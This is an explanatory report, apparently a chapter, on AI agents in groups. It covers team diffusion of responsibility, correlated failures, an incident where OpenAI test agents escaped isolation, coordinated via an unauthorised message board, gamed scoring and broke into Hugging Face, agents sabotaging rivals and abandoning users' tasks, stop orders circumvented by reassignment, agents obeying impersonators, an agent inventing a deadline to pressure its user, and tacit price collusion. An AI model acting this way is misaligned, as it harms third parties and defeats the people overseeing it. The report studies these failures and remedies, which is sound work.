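The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility. A team of agents can miss a harm because no agent runs the finished program and sees what it does to patients. Or an agent may see the harm but do nothing because the fault is outside its own part of the work.

To separate these, the researchers had a model read the record of every run and mark whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. In the ordinary teams, some agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of runs. Averaged over the five models, teams scored 24 points below single agents. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the program and noticed the harm reduced this gap to 17 points, and also adjusting for whether any agent tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4. So about 7 points of the gap are associated with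 failing to discover the harm and about 13 with failing to act on it.

These shares are less certain than the gap. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random but did not control which teams tested and fixed their programs, and those teams may have differed in other ways. The model that marked the records also knew each run's final score, although it had to support every mark with a quotation. Even so, the result suggests better testing inside a team would not be enough, since much of the loss came after an agent had seen the problem.

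On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap. Agents rarely noticed any harm, and with Mythos Preview no ordinary team did. A full list of 50 articles also could not meet the stated goal of 5% misinformation. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were reliable, so at least 10% of any full list was misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well, but the news results only partly at best.

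### Which remedies worked

Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably bring teams back to the single agent's level. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Making each coder get approval from a reviewer did not close the gap, whether the reviewer was a specialist, another coder or the manager, and it still did not when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program was unreliable too. So was requiring coders to report problems to the manager. (The manager could read the code but had no tools for editing it, which may have contributed.)

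On the sepsis task, the most effective single change was making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. This raised the average safety score by 26 points. Having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work raised it by 15 points. The document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious; it did not make agents test more or notice more harm. Together, the two measures raised the average by 32 points and also helped in the worst runs. Only this combination worked reliably across models.

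The combination did well on the other tasks too. On the news task, it brought teams to within a few points of a single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained. Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consultancy tasks with teams of eleven or twelve agents. The gap was clear with Opus 4.1, less consistent with Opus 4.7 and smaller with the other models. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to raise the team's score above a single agent's, and adding the written requirements raised it further.

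The researchers assume that a team should match the single agent's compromise between safety and cost, which is open to question. A program that treated every patient would have a perfect safety score but ruinous costs. But treating a patient with sepsis costs only $3,500 more than sending that patient home to die, so the saving hardly seems to justify the 59-point fall. A more serious limitation is that all five models were Anthropic's and every team ran on a single model. Shen and colleagues included two OpenAI models, but nobody has yet shown that a safety lead works with another company's models or in a mixed team.

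### Stopping one agent and stopping the group

In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal. The others stopped emailing them and continued the work, so the refusals had little effect on the final document. A safeguard that stops a single agent can fail in a team because the other agents can do the work without the one that objects.

The same reasoning applies to instructions from people. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, but a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a whole. Suppose a manager agent has to keep a service running and reassigns the work of any agent that stops. A person tells one worker agent to stop, and it does. The manager then gives the job to another worker, which has not received the order. Every agent has obeyed every instruction it received from a person, yet the service continues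 against that person's wishes.

The consultancy experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because agents refused tasks in it and no person tried to stop the team. But the failure in the invented case can happen even when every agent obeys, if the manager gives a stopped worker's task to another worker. Whoever builds the team can prevent this by making a stop order apply to the task and reach every agent that could take the task on.

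### Many copies acting alike

None of the fifty developers could have prevented the medicine shortage by changing only its own agent. If one developer had supplied all fifty agents, it could have prevented the shortage with a single change to its software.

The shortage is an example of correlated failure, where many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, training or information. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake on 1% of days. If 50 agents make it independently, they will average one mistake every two days, and there is practically no chance that all 50 will make it on the same day. If all 50 always make it on the same days, the average is unchanged, but every agent fails on one day in a hundred. Testing a single agent would show a 1% error rate in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous for anything that needs most of the agents to work.

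*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports such a failure in a simulated commute. Every day, 50 agents running on a small OpenAI model choose between two identical roads. The journey on a road used by *n* agents lasts 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

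The average journey took 64 minutes when the agents received a daily tip naming the road that was less crowded the day before. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents used the same road, and most gave reasons that mentioned other drivers crowding the alternative, which stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The researchers continued all ten runs to the hundredth day, and none recovered.

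Each agent's choice would have been sensible if the others had behaved as the warning predicted. But every agent received the warning and nearly all responded in the same way, which made it harmful. The warning was useful when only a minority received it. When 5 agents in a group of 20 received it and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, the average travel time was 65 minutes, compared with 95 when all 20 received it.

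People responded differently. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split, including those who saw the tip and the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. The overall average of about 71 minutes obscures this gap. If the agents had been real assistants, the developer's own customers would have had the longer journeys.

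The effect was strongest in the OpenAI model, though its agents did not fully lock onto one road when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction without locking onto one road. Exactly this traffic jam won't necessarily occur with every model.

A second study found a related problem in newer models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents send jobs to two simulated servers, A and B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. In the key test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. They also received a correct record showing that a job had just succeeded on A. A could process six jobs and B two, and any jobs beyond a server's capacity were not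 completed, so the group could finish at most eight.

With four of the five models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all or nearly all the agents chose A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. An agent that chose A along with everyone else had a two-in-three chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed by choosing B. Agents running the fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake. They favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

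The agents had identical inputs, and copies of one model with identical inputs have the same probability of choosing A. For most of the models, that probability was close to 100%. A probability of about 74% would have spread the agents well enough, by chance alone, to complete 7.4 jobs on average. Imitation does not explain the result, because the agents could not see one another's choices.

Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number had no such benefit. Telling the agents how many others were competing did not solve the problem in the two models where the researchers tried it. The random numbers had almost no effect on two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, though Haiku did spread out when given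 an explicit rule for turning each number into a choice.

Acting alike is not always harmful. The loss disappeared when Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of jobs to six or gave the agents a second chance to submit. Both studies are small simulations with artificial rules, but they show that a population of copies can get a bad result even when each copy has correct information and chooses sensibly, and that a developer can sometimes improve the result by making the copies' inputs differ.

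### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during a test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The main outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

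To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Stuck agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service meant for installing software, and began working together on ways to cheat. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

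The agents divided up the work, and some gave assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents declined to take part, and a few argued against particular steps, but as in the simulated consultancy, a few refusals did not stop the group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go.

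OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and had never applied others to these tests. It turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, although it already used them on much of its other work. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

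In a test of hacking, a developer has good reason to turn off a classifier that blocks hacking. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, because it would not have interfered with the agents' exercises. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

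OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing similar things. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. The next day the agents had a new message board. The leaders who handled the outage had not understood that agents were communicating or why this mattered, though others in the company had seen them do it.

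This was a problem of many hands inside one company. OpenAI was the model developer, the agent developer, the deployer and the principal, so it was clearly the organisation responsible for the agents. In May, it might reasonably have claimed to be surprised. But its staff had seen a specific kind of failure by the end of June, so it is a much weaker excuse to say that nobody could have predicted each step of the later attack.

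The agents' motive is one of several points still in dispute. OpenAI describes their attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which it did not. The disagreement matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

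The accounts also differ on how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have created them in other incidents. This makes it harder to treat the communication, at least, as an outlier.

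It is also unclear how much the missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI reports that in a later test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of the safeguards, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and plans for reform. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without acknowledgement. METR had so much material to read that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and warns that this may have introduced errors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents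 as agents improve.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It also says the incident was likely to raise questions about liability. Lack of malice matters to blame, but Hugging Face had no part in the test and no way to make it safer.

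### Who must answer for the whole group

The sepsis experiments give a developer good reason to put one agent in charge of a team's overall safety and to let it change any part of the work. But if agents cannot be responsible, a person or department in the company also has to answer for the whole system.

That person needs enough authority to stop it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to act even though they had the relevant information, which the people who did act in July lacked. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because staff will pause when they are unsure, whereas in June the test continued.

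Training every agent to take more responsibility for the group could reduce one problem and worsen another. The coders in the sepsis experiment did too little outside their assigned work, while OpenAI's agents did far too much, and an agent trained to fix other agents' work may also be more likely to join their projects. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly say that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible. A clearly defined safety role avoids some of this difficulty by giving one agent wide authority within the team while the others keep to their tasks. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

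A developer that releases many copies of an agent should assess them as a population. For a navigation assistant, that means finding out what happens to traffic when a large share of drivers use it, and whose journeys get longer. The developer should assess any message it sends to all the copies at once in the same way, since a single added sentence was enough to cause the jam in the road experiment. If the copies crowd together, the developer can vary their inputs, give them a rule for spreading out, or limit how many act at the same time.

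These duties fall on different companies when one trains the model and another builds the team. The company that builds the team knows the task and decides how to divide the work, which agents can communicate, and whether anyone has authority over the result. It should therefore appoint the safety lead, make sure a stop order reaches every agent, and test the team it intends to use. It cannot rely on the model developer's tests of a single agent, because published experiments have shown that these can be very poor predictors of a team's behaviour.

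The model developer cannot test every team of agents that its customers might build, but it can test some common arrangements, publish how the results differ from those of a single agent, and train the model to behave better in groups. If it also sells tools for building teams, it could include a safety lead and a written safety specification by default. It should not advertise a model as safe in teams based only on tests with one agent. A company that both trains the model and assembles the team, as OpenAI did, has all of these duties.

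The case is harder when nobody planned for the agents to share a model. Most prominent agents run on models from three companies, so fifty hospitals could buy purchasing agents from fifty firms and all be running the same model. None of those firms would know that the others' agents were likely to react to a shortage the same way. The model developer might know which firms use its model, but it might not know what their agents were ordering, and finding out could mean reading confidential business data. It could still test whether copies of its model tend to make the same choices when supplies run short, and warn the firms if they do.

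## When agents serve different people

In the sepsis and consultancy experiments, every agent in a team worked on the same task for the same client. Agents that work for different people can come into conflict even when none of them malfunctions. If two hospitals both want a wholesaler's last 40 doses, each hospital's agent does its job by getting them. The developer owes its customer an agent that tries hard, but its duty to the other hospital, which never dealt with it, is less obvious.

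In recent experiments, some agents mistreated strangers to benefit their users, and others sacrificed their users' interests because a stranger asked them to.

### Separate agents and a shared resource

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when people who share a limited resource each use their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and used up to five models in each. They compared teams, in which every user had a separate agent, with a single coordinator agent that received everyone's requests. Except where noted, the agents in a team could message one another.

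In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance of AI usage that was too small for all their jobs. Each researcher told an agent about deadlines and the consequences of missing them. The agents could start, shrink or cancel jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64% and the separate agents 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Teams that could not communicate scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

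Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. This resembles diffusion of responsibility in a team with one client, but here each idle agent also failed the particular researcher it was assigned to help.

Some agents interfered with other people's work. Those running on OpenAI's models and on the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5's never did. (A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's, so the comparison between companies is less certain than the scores.)

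Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. But the lab's higher total does little for a researcher who wakes up to find one of their jobs gone and had no chance to object. If the lab wants agents to remove less important jobs, it can announce that rule beforehand.

In another setting, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, each with their own agent. An agent could fit its patient in only by moving someone else's routine appointment. A case counted as a success if the urgent patient got an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. In half the scenarios the patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over several calls. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

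| Model | Separate agents, several calls | Coordinator, several calls | Separate agents, one call | Coordinator, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 85 | 71 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 60 | 85 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 93 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 68 | 76 | 83 | 92 |

If anything, these agents were too reluctant to disturb a stranger on their own patient's behalf, so selfishness doesn't explain their failures. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked their patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They also usually had the information they needed. In 80% of the cases Opus 5 missed when facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end.

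Three added instructions largely fixed this. Every agent had to insist on a same-day appointment for an urgent patient, act on information that came through another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but apparently without these instructions, which might have helped them too.

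The remaining failures were often more mundane. When personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached its input. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

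### What the coordinator comparison can show

The coordinator is a useful benchmark because it faced the same shortages and ran on the same model. If it could satisfy more people, scarcity alone does not explain why the separate agents did worse.

However, loyalty may not explain it either. Unlike the team, the coordinator had no side to take, but it also saw every request and didn't have to wait for anyone. The results in the clinic and the unread messages suggest that these practical advantages mattered a great deal. A cleaner test of loyalty would give separate agents the same information and vary only whom they served.

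The comparison also doesn't show that people should share one agent. A coordinator needs everyone's private information and trust, which competing firms would be unwise to give. The researchers decided how much each job was worth, and a user whose job they rated low might reasonably prefer a partisan agent, even if the group did worse. Among strangers, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a coordinator.

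### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Those scenarios allowed a reasonable compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents could not all carry out their instructions. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

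Every model tested got into a conflict. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own software as a rival's. Some wrote malicious software that continued the attack automatically.

How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts either ended with one agent forcibly shutting out the others or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. This is encouraging, but some of the Mythos agents had locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce. More capable models could also take forceful action faster.

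Agents can also reach a truce by abandoning a user's instructions. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program run fastest. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and it won. The losers gave up the task their users had set. The contest settled the matter peacefully, but the users should have chosen the language.

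The conditions were artificial. The researchers chose tasks that could not coexist, put the agents on one machine and kept them unaware of one another at the start. An ordinary company would probably notice that three people had ordered three different rewrites. The experiment gives little idea of how often such conflicts happen at work, although Anthropic says that something it had seen in real use inspired the design. It does show that an agent can sabotage other people's work without being told to, which a request to rewrite a program in a new language does not ordinarily authorize.

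### Agents that obey the wrong person

An agent can also fail by being too accommodating. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a few live agents that ran on Claude and Kimi models. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and broad control over their own machines. Each had an owner, but other people could message it too.

The agents did most of what these strangers asked unless a request looked obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused one person's request for its owner's social security number, but disclosed it when that person asked for the whole email that contained it.

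In another case, an agent published the names of six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, the agent offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and every further offer until the agent had deleted information from its memory and agreed to leave the server. The agent then refused to respond to other users. The complaint was legitimate, but deleting the name would have resolved most of it.

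Obeying an apparent owner could be just as harmful. Shortly after the two weeks, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and told it that a named man was planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to all its contacts. The man was fictional, but the accusation would have seriously damaged a real person's reputation. Checking the sender's identity would have stopped this attack, but it would not help if the real owner spread a false accusation.

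The agents also refused some harmful requests. One would not forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another rejected more than a dozen attempts to trick it into ignoring its safety rules. The study shows that the failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every failed attempt. The systems were also early prototypes.

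*Agents of Chaos* attributes many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent serves, whom it may affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent. Better identity checks would help with part of this, but an agent also needs to distinguish between obeying strangers and considering their interests. The agent that handed over the emails was wrong to obey a stranger, and it also ignored the interests of the people who had written them. In cases like this, loyalty to the owner and concern for third parties are both reasons to refuse.

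### Bargaining between unequal agents

Loyalty and concern for others conflict more directly when agents bargain over money. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without checking with their users after trading began.

The company also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was at least a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku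 sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so users could not make up for a weaker model that way.

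The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the size of the gap may not carry over to rents or salaries. The estimates could also be too high if Opus was better at picking promising deals. But someone with a weaker agent may also be easier to cheat, as well as getting a worse price from an honest counterparty. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had models choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with about 62% for the Sonnet models.

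*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It expresses doubt that either will come easily. Matching agents by ability could also leave people with weak agents trading mostly with one another, and it would not help a tenant whose only possible landlord uses a strong agent. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequality. Many people now negotiate with large companies without any representation, and even a mediocre agent might improve their position.

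A developer does not wrong the other side just by building a good negotiator, any more than a lawyer wrongs an opponent by being skilled. But *Project Deal* was unusual because one company supplied the agents on both sides. When a developer's expensive model bargains against its cheap one, both users are its customers, and the better it serves one, the worse the deal the other gets. At a minimum, the developer should tell buyers of the cheap model how that model performs against stronger ones, because they are unlikely to find out for themselves.

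### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to treat people other than the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) uses the word "principals" more broadly than usual, to cover Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and says that the interests of third parties count too.

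Under the constitution, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It need not follow other AI agents' instructions, but it should be courteous to them as long as they are courteous too, and it may treat hostile ones with suspicion. It should treat an instruction in an email or another agent's message as information about the situation, not as an order.

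Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies, though Claude may withhold information. One reason given is that Claude deals with so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, and organised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. The value "care" includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected and respect for social and professional norms. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that agents should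 carefully control their side effects when they fill in details that an instruction leaves out. An agent that cancels a stranger's job to make room for its user's would have trouble meeting that standard.

General values do not settle difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do when the answer is unclear. Bargaining has many hard cases. An agent that is considerate to the other side might politely decline to reveal its user's highest price, which costs the user nothing, or might point out that the other side has made an expensive mistake, which would cost the user money.

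Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. When Paliskara and colleagues simulated shared meals and trips, more than half of the runs with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 included claims about people that the agents' information did not support. These claims may have been mistakes rather than lies, but someone who relied on them would still be misled.

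### The comparison with lawyers and brokers

The law has had to decide how loyal people must be when they act for others. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes an American definition in which a human agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, in a fiduciary relationship. Roughly, this means that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own, but not that the principal's interests override everyone else's. Boise State's *Part 4*, a chapter of a business law textbook, notes that agency often also involves a third party, and so three separate relationships.

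When American lawyers negotiate for a client, their professional rules forbid them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side, but generally don't require them to volunteer facts that hurt the client. A statement about how little the client would accept usually doesn't count as a statement of fact under these rules, because by convention nobody expects it to be literally true. Brokers work under similar limits, and in many US states a seller's estate agent has to tell buyers about serious known defects in a house.

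Suppose an AI agent is selling a bicycle for someone who would accept $50. The agent may ask for $65 and decline to say how low its user would go. Like a lawyer, it should not falsely claim to have another offer of $60. A lawyer might get away with saying that the client would never take less than $60, but under Anthropic's rule Claude should not say that either.

There are good reasons to hold an AI agent to the stricter standard. The convention works among lawyers because both sides know it, but a person bargaining with an unfamiliar agent may take its statements literally. If a model has learned to bluff, every copy of it may bluff, whereas a dishonest lawyer misleads only a few people. Lawyers can also lose their licences for dishonesty. Such penalties do not work on software, so its developer has to do more in advance to make it honest.

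Honesty protects users as well. In one exchange from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, an agent seeking its own user's approval for a deal invented a two-minute deadline and threatened to accept the deal itself if the user did not object in time. A single example doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that an agent willing to mislead people to close a deal may also mislead its own user.

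### The case for undivided loyalty

Many people would still object to an agent that gave any weight to the other side. Suppose a tenant's agent is negotiating the rent and agrees to pay $50 a month more because the landlord has a large mortgage. The tenant is paying for a kindness she did not choose. She may never find out, since the people with weaker agents in *Project Deal* did not notice that their deals were worse. The landlord also has an agent, whose job is to bring up the mortgage. If only the tenant's agent considers both sides, both agents give weight to the landlord's interests but only one gives weight to the tenant's.

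The objection is also about power. A developer that trains its model to go easy on landlords makes that decision for every tenant who uses the model. The developer could also favour its business partners and call this fairness. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* presents agents as a way for people to stand up to the online platforms that now have great power over them. This works only if the agents are firmly on their users' side.

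This argument is convincing about price. An agent should not give away its user's money out of sympathy for the other side unless the user wants it to. Anthropic's rule is compatible with this, because Claude is not supposed to represent the other party's interests.

But the argument does not justify deception or sabotage. The tenant has no right to forge the landlord's papers, so she cannot give an agent that right. The same reasoning applies to the agents that cancelled other researchers' jobs and the ones that locked each other out of a shared machine. Their users would not have been entitled to do these things themselves, so an agent that refuses to do them does not violate its user's rights.

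The argument also doesn't work for people who, unlike the landlord, have no agent speaking for them, such as the man in the false accusation. When an agent could seriously harm someone outside the negotiation, it has to take that person into account because no one else will.

Conflicts can still arise when everyone acts within their rights. Both hospitals are entitled to order the last 40 doses, and a purchasing agent knows too little about the other hospital's patients to decide who needs them more. It must not exaggerate its own patients' needs, but it has no duty to hold back. The wholesaler is in a better position to set a limit or an order of priority. Paliskara and colleagues found some support for this in a test where four programmers wanted their changes in the same release, but there wasn't time for all of them. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible result on their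 own, and about 97% once they knew the release manager's order of priority. The test was small, but it suggests that a rule from whoever controls the resource can remove much of the need for agents to sacrifice their users' interests. An agent that follows such a rule isn't disloyal, because the rule binds its user as well.

Developers can put these limits into practice at different points. A model developer can train a model not to lie or attack other people's work. An agent developer can make sure the agent knows who its owner is, reads its messages before it commits to anything, and stops to ask when its instructions conflict with someone else's. The agent should ask its user before giving up a task, even if the agents have agreed on a fair way to choose a winner.

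Users also need to know in advance what their agents won't do. A tenant who knows that her agent will not lie for her can decide to negotiate the rent herself. If the developer hid this from her, she would have good reason to feel betrayed.

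## When pricing agents collude without being told to

When competing shops let agents set their prices, shoppers usually have no part in the process, unlike a tenant and a landlord who each bargain through their own agent. Shoppers depend on the shops' rivalry to keep prices down. Competition law protects that rivalry, mainly by forbidding competitors to agree on prices. But pricing agents can reach the prices a cartel would charge without any agreement, and someone who examined one of the agents alone would find only a program that sets prices to earn money for its owner.

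Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding one another for high prices and punishing cuts. Collusion is explicit if the sellers communicate about it and tacit if they only watch one another's prices.

### How agents learn to keep prices high

Suppose two kiosks sell the same drinks, and each lets a learning program set its price every week. If both charge a low price, each earns $20 a week. If both charge a high price, each earns $40. If one undercuts the other, it earns $55 and the other earns $5. In a single week, the low price is better whatever the rival does. Over many weeks, the programs can learn something else:

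1. Each program starts by trying prices almost at random and recording the profits that follow.
2. One program cuts its price while the other's is high, and earns $55 instead of $40.
3. The other program is now earning $5. It finds that cutting its own price brings this up to $20, so it learns to answer a cut with a cut.
4. The first program's records now show that a cut earns $55 once and $20 in the weeks after. Over three weeks that comes to $95, compared with $120 at the high price.
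5. When both programs happen to try the high price again, both go back to earning $40, so each learns that withdrawing a cut pays.

Nobody wrote an instruction to punish the rival. The programs only had to see each other's prices and give enough weight to later profits.

A common measure of the result is the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

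Monopoly profit here is what each kiosk would earn if one owner set both prices. If the kiosks earn $36 each, the profit gain is (36 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.8. The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel.

A high score is not proof of collusion, because a program that never learned to undercut the other would also score well. A better test is to force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates.

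### Evidence from before 2026

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* using Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run. With two sellers, the profit gain was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over the next several rounds. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than would be practical for a real shop.

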